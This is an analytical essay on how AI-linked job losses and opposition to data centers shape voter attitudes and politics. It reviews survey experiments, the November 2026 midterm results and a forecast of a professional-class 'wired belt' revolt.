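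Even if AI caused all of those cuts, they equal only about half of 1 percent of the jobs lost to layoffs and business closures in a normal ten months. The count leaves out jobs that employers decided not to fill, where AI's effect is clearest. A graduate whose application goes unanswered can't easily tell whether the cause was AI, interest rates or offshoring, so beginners may be the most likely of all affected workers to blame the wrong thing.

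### AI compared with offshoring

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, tested whether people judge AI and offshoring by the same criteria. In a conjoint experiment, they asked 6,000 people in the United States and Canada to evaluate invented scenarios whose features varied at random. A scenario might, for instance, combine a fall in prices with a loss of jobs. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered to people.

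People were at least as sensitive to price changes as to employment changes, for both AI and offshoring. They also preferred AI to offshoring. This preference was strongest among Democrats, while Republicans and Canadians varied more in their support.

The preference for AI over offshoring fits Margalit's finding that voters punished presidents more for jobs lost to foreign competitors than for jobs lost to American competitors. Both results suggest that the same number of layoffs will cause less anger if the work goes to software than if it goes to a foreign office. But most Americans want the government to discourage offshoring, so they could prefer AI to offshoring and still object to losing jobs to AI.

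Cheap Chinese goods did not prevent a backlash against trade, perhaps because shoppers seldom connected lower prices with trade agreements. If AI lowers the price of services that people notice, such as legal advice or tutoring, many voters may accept some job losses in return. If people instead associate AI with higher electricity bills, they will blame it for those as well as for lost jobs. An experiment with invented scenarios can't show which connection people will make, because the researchers tell participants what happens to prices.

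Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who gains from AI already differ by party. They used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. A significant part of the public saw AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. People with those beliefs tended to support policies that delay job losses rather than policies that help workers adapt.

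If people want delay, compensation may do less to calm them than it did after trade losses, when approved aid reduced the electoral penalty for presidents. Paying a displaced clerk doesn't meet a demand to keep the clerk's job. The survey does not establish that beliefs about AI led people to a party, because supporters may have adopted the views of their party's politicians.

In an experiment by Gallego and colleagues, telling people about the risks of technology raised their support for slowing it down but not for compensating workers. Zhang found that such information changed people's beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) cite both results in *Rage Against the Machine?* and suspect that reading about a technology is too weak an experience to change much.

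### What happened when people used ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues therefore had people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave everyone three tasks:

- improve an email about a dispute at work
- judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive
- answer questions about a complicated text.

In one experiment, researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. Afterwards, they asked both groups about AI, politics and their jobs.

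Haslberger and colleagues found that people in the ChatGPT group were more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left than the others, but were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They also had more positive views of AI and were less likely to support government limits on it. This only partly fits the usual theory that people who see what a technology can do will fear for their jobs and then want more protection from the state.

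Haslberger and colleagues explain this as concern for others. Someone who writes a better email with ChatGPT may expect to benefit but realize that less skilled colleagues could suffer, and so support help for them. This resembles the sociotropic voting that followed import competition. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not registered it before the experiment and had predicted that fear would rise.

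The finding about fear is less solid than the finding about attitudes. With groups of this size, only a difference of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation or more is statistically significant, so the study could have missed a small rise in fear. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account when most people had never used it, and early users are probably more confident than others. They also used a 2023 model for less than half an hour. Someone who watches a 2026 agent finish a day's work may draw a different conclusion about their own job.

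The leftward shift also contrasts with the politics of earlier automation. Haslberger and colleagues cite several American and European studies in which the people most harmed by technological change were more likely to support the populist right or other parties opposed to the status quo. The results may differ because the earlier studies concern people who lost out, while the ChatGPT users mostly expected to gain. Because the experiment made AI look useful, it can't show how people will vote after AI has replaced them.

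### Why concern about jobs has not mobilized people

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why politicians had given AI so little attention. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most knew little about AI and automation, but many were pessimistic about the effect on jobs and wanted the government to act. The researchers also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, to measure something closer to political action than opinion.

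Battiston and colleagues then showed people competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved policy opinions in the expected directions but made people less willing to take part in petitions. Support for the more extreme petitions fell, which reduced polarization. They conclude that technologies with very uncertain effects may not polarize voters the way past economic shocks did, and that politicians have had good reason to avoid the issue.

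Signing a petition takes more effort than answering a survey, but it is an imperfect substitute for voting. A person who hears an argument once may also react differently after hearing it for months from a party they trust. Still, the experiment is a reason not to infer a coming revolt from polls, because eight in ten adults can want the government to protect workers without many of them doing anything about it.

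Eight months after this research appeared, AI was prominent in the American midterm elections. The campaigns concentrated on data centers, so this contradicts the research less than it may seem. A voter who is unsure whether AI will take anyone's job in five years still knows where a proposed data center would go.

### The November 2026 midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favoring faster AI development spent heavily but struggled to turn the money into victories.

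Data centers divided the parties more than jobs did in the midterm campaign. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on jobs and the economy, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers.

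The ads linked the buildings to the cost of living. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the builders received tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity and had trouble getting water. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations, and defeated him. People in secure jobs could make these complaints about prices and favoritism as easily as people facing layoffs.

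Exit polls show that voters cared about data centers but are weak evidence that the issue changed many votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But large majorities of all voters opposed having one nearby, and Democrats were winning nationally, so most opponents could have backed Democrats even if nobody had based their vote on the issue. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

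Newsweek makes the stronger claim that lawmakers with the most favorable records on AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 (87 percent) were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar districts. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans there. Newsweek's Senate figure is wrong, since two boosters among five defeated Republicans is 40 percent, not 60.

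The economy better explains the overall result. About four in ten voters called it the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CBS News reports that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats in House races, two years after economic discontent helped Trump win. Anti-incumbent voting, the most consistent response to trade losses in the United States, can explain both elections without AI.

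Local ballot measures are better evidence of how voters view data centers, because that was the only issue they were deciding. Cameron cites a count by J.P. Morgan Asset Management in which 40 of 41 local measures went against development. Opponents probably put such measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the count overstates opposition in the rest of the country, but the result is still lopsided.

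Nobody seems to have published an estimate yet of whether places with more AI-exposed jobs moved further toward the Democrats in 2026. Judging by the number of announced layoffs, any direct effect was probably tiny. At Margalit's rates of one vote for every 3.5 to 7.1 jobs lost to trade, the Republicans would have lost between 17,000 and 35,000 votes nationwide from the 121,401 announced job cuts. Fear of future losses could have affected many more people, but nobody has measured how it changed votes.

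### How the two complaints overlap

Anger about jobs and anger about data centers are hard to separate completely. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes growing public anger over AI-linked layoffs alongside signs against data centers in the Philadelphia suburbs. Someone who fears for their job has no way to vote against the software, but can sign a petition against a data center that might run it. Clerical jobs are spread across the country, as Autor notes in remarking that there is no clerical capital of America, but a data center gives opponents of AI a place to protest.

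Blocking a local data center, however, does almost nothing to protect local jobs, because a bank in Ohio can replace its clerks with an AI system that runs in Virginia. If many communities refused data centers, the shortage of computing could slow AI's spread across the country, but each community would get only a small share of that benefit. Opposing a local data center makes sense for voters worried about electricity or water, but for those worried about work, it resembles the misattribution of 2016, when voters blamed foreign factories.

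The two complaints may also lead to different policies. A state can protect customers from higher electricity bills by making data centers pay for their own power lines. That would satisfy many opponents but leave employers free to replace clerks. Voters who want protection from displacement would need a different policy, and few politicians have offered one. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI but wouldn't prevent those layoffs.

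### The "wired belt" prediction

In *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, published in the Financial Times, Chakravorti predicts a revolt by the professional class. He argues that factory workers who lost their jobs to NAFTA or China suffered both from the layoffs and from being ignored. Lacking professional networks and media experience, they turned to a populist who expressed their anger. Displaced professionals, he argues, would be harder to ignore. For example, a laid-off journalist in suburban Atlanta could start a newsletter, question candidates and organize other people.

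He also argues that these professionals live in politically competitive places. By the Tufts estimates, seven swing states have one-sixth of the 9.3 million jobs at risk. He names suburban counties where a few thousand votes can matter, such as Bucks in Pennsylvania and Maricopa in Arizona. He thought these voters could turn out in large numbers in 2026 and be decisive by 2028.

Some of the evidence on trade supports him. High earners became less supportive of trade in 2004 although few of them had lost anything, and professionals might turn against AI just as quickly. The swing-state arithmetic is also plausible if the job losses occur. One-sixth of 9.3 million jobs is about 1.55 million. Wisconsin has about a tenth of the population of the seven usual swing states, so it would lose about 155,000 jobs. At Margalit's rates, the party in office would then lose between 22,000 and 44,000 votes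 there, compared with Trump's 2024 margin of about 29,000.

But each step of that calculation favors the prediction. The 9.3 million figure depends on an assumed pace of adoption and counts only gross losses. Margalit's rates apply to jobs lost to trade, which voters punished more heavily than other job losses. The swing states also aren't unusually exposed, since they have about 18 percent of the country's people and a slightly smaller share of the jobs at risk. Votes there matter more because elections are close, which would be equally true if voters were angry about rent or gasoline.

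The prediction has other weaknesses:

- **Many of these professionals already vote against Trump's party.** Silicon Valley, Boston and New York are heavily Democratic, so under a Republican president their residents have few votes left to withdraw. They could cause more of an upset under a Democratic one, or in primaries.
- **The people affected so far are mostly young.** Young adults vote less often than older ones and have had less time to build the networks that Chakravorti describes.
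- **Professional networks also help people find work.** Those with savings and contacts may be back in a job before the next election. The office clerks and secretaries who would struggle most have fewer of these advantages, and they are not the suburban professionals he has in mind.
- **Losing work can make people less politically active.** The slower growth in Democratic donations near Boeing's plant after its layoffs is one example.

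None of these points rules out a revolt by 2028. The second and third would matter less if AI agents began to replace experienced programmers and analysts, because those workers vote regularly and similar jobs would be disappearing at the same time. The 2026 midterms don't settle the question either, because the anger that candidates used came largely from communities that did not want a data center, and few professionals had lost their jobs yet.

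The evidence on offshoring suggests that graduates could turn against AI without supporting a nationalist, so a revolt would not have to resemble the one in the Rust Belt. Chakravorti's remedies include wage insurance, a modest levy on productivity gains from AI and public money for retraining, which are closer to ordinary social policy than to populism.

### AI and the conditions for polarization

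Seven conditions were present when trade losses polarized voters. Data centers meet more of them than AI job losses do:

| Condition | AI job losses so far | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses large enough locally to affect other residents | Not yet, since they are small and widely spread | Yes, where residents blame them for higher bills or water problems |
| Someone to blame | Partly, since AI companies are well known but the cause of a layoff is often unclear | Yes, the builder and the officials who approved it |
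| Aid small compared with the losses | Probably, especially for graduates who have never had a job | Yes, according to critics who say builders got tax breaks while residents paid more |
| People can't easily move away | Partly, since professionals can move but other cities are exposed too | Probably, for homeowners |
| A politician makes the issue prominent and offers a remedy | Few so far, and the proposals are modest | Yes, many candidates promised restrictions |
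| Groups blame different things or trust different politicians | Partly, since beliefs about AI follow party lines but concern about jobs does not | Partly, since politicians disagree much more than voters do |
| Many affected voters live where moderates hold competitive seats | Unknown | Unknown, although several defeated Republicans held competitive seats |

Opposition to data centers may have helped Democrats without polarizing voters, because most people in both parties share it. Trade losses divided voters when different groups saw the same loss differently, as people in white and minority areas did after the China shock. AI could still become divisive in the same way. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, so both parties could try to claim the issue, and they might offer very different accounts of who is to blame.

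Democrats could easily blame technology companies and President Trump, who supported them. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Republicans who want to keep supporting data centers could instead direct anger about jobs toward immigrants and foreign workers. The 2016 survey evidence suggests that some workers would accept that explanation, including people whose jobs face no foreign competition. The claim would be most believable at a company that had cut staff at home and was hiring abroad.

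Goldman Sachs economists, whom Cameron quotes, say that AI has not yet caused a wave of layoffs and that its full effects might appear only in a recession. In past recessions, employers cut routine jobs sharply and did not restore them afterwards. Voters usually punish the party in office for a recession whatever its causes, so a large swing against that party would be poor evidence of a revolt against AI unless the swing was larger among people who had lost their jobs to AI.
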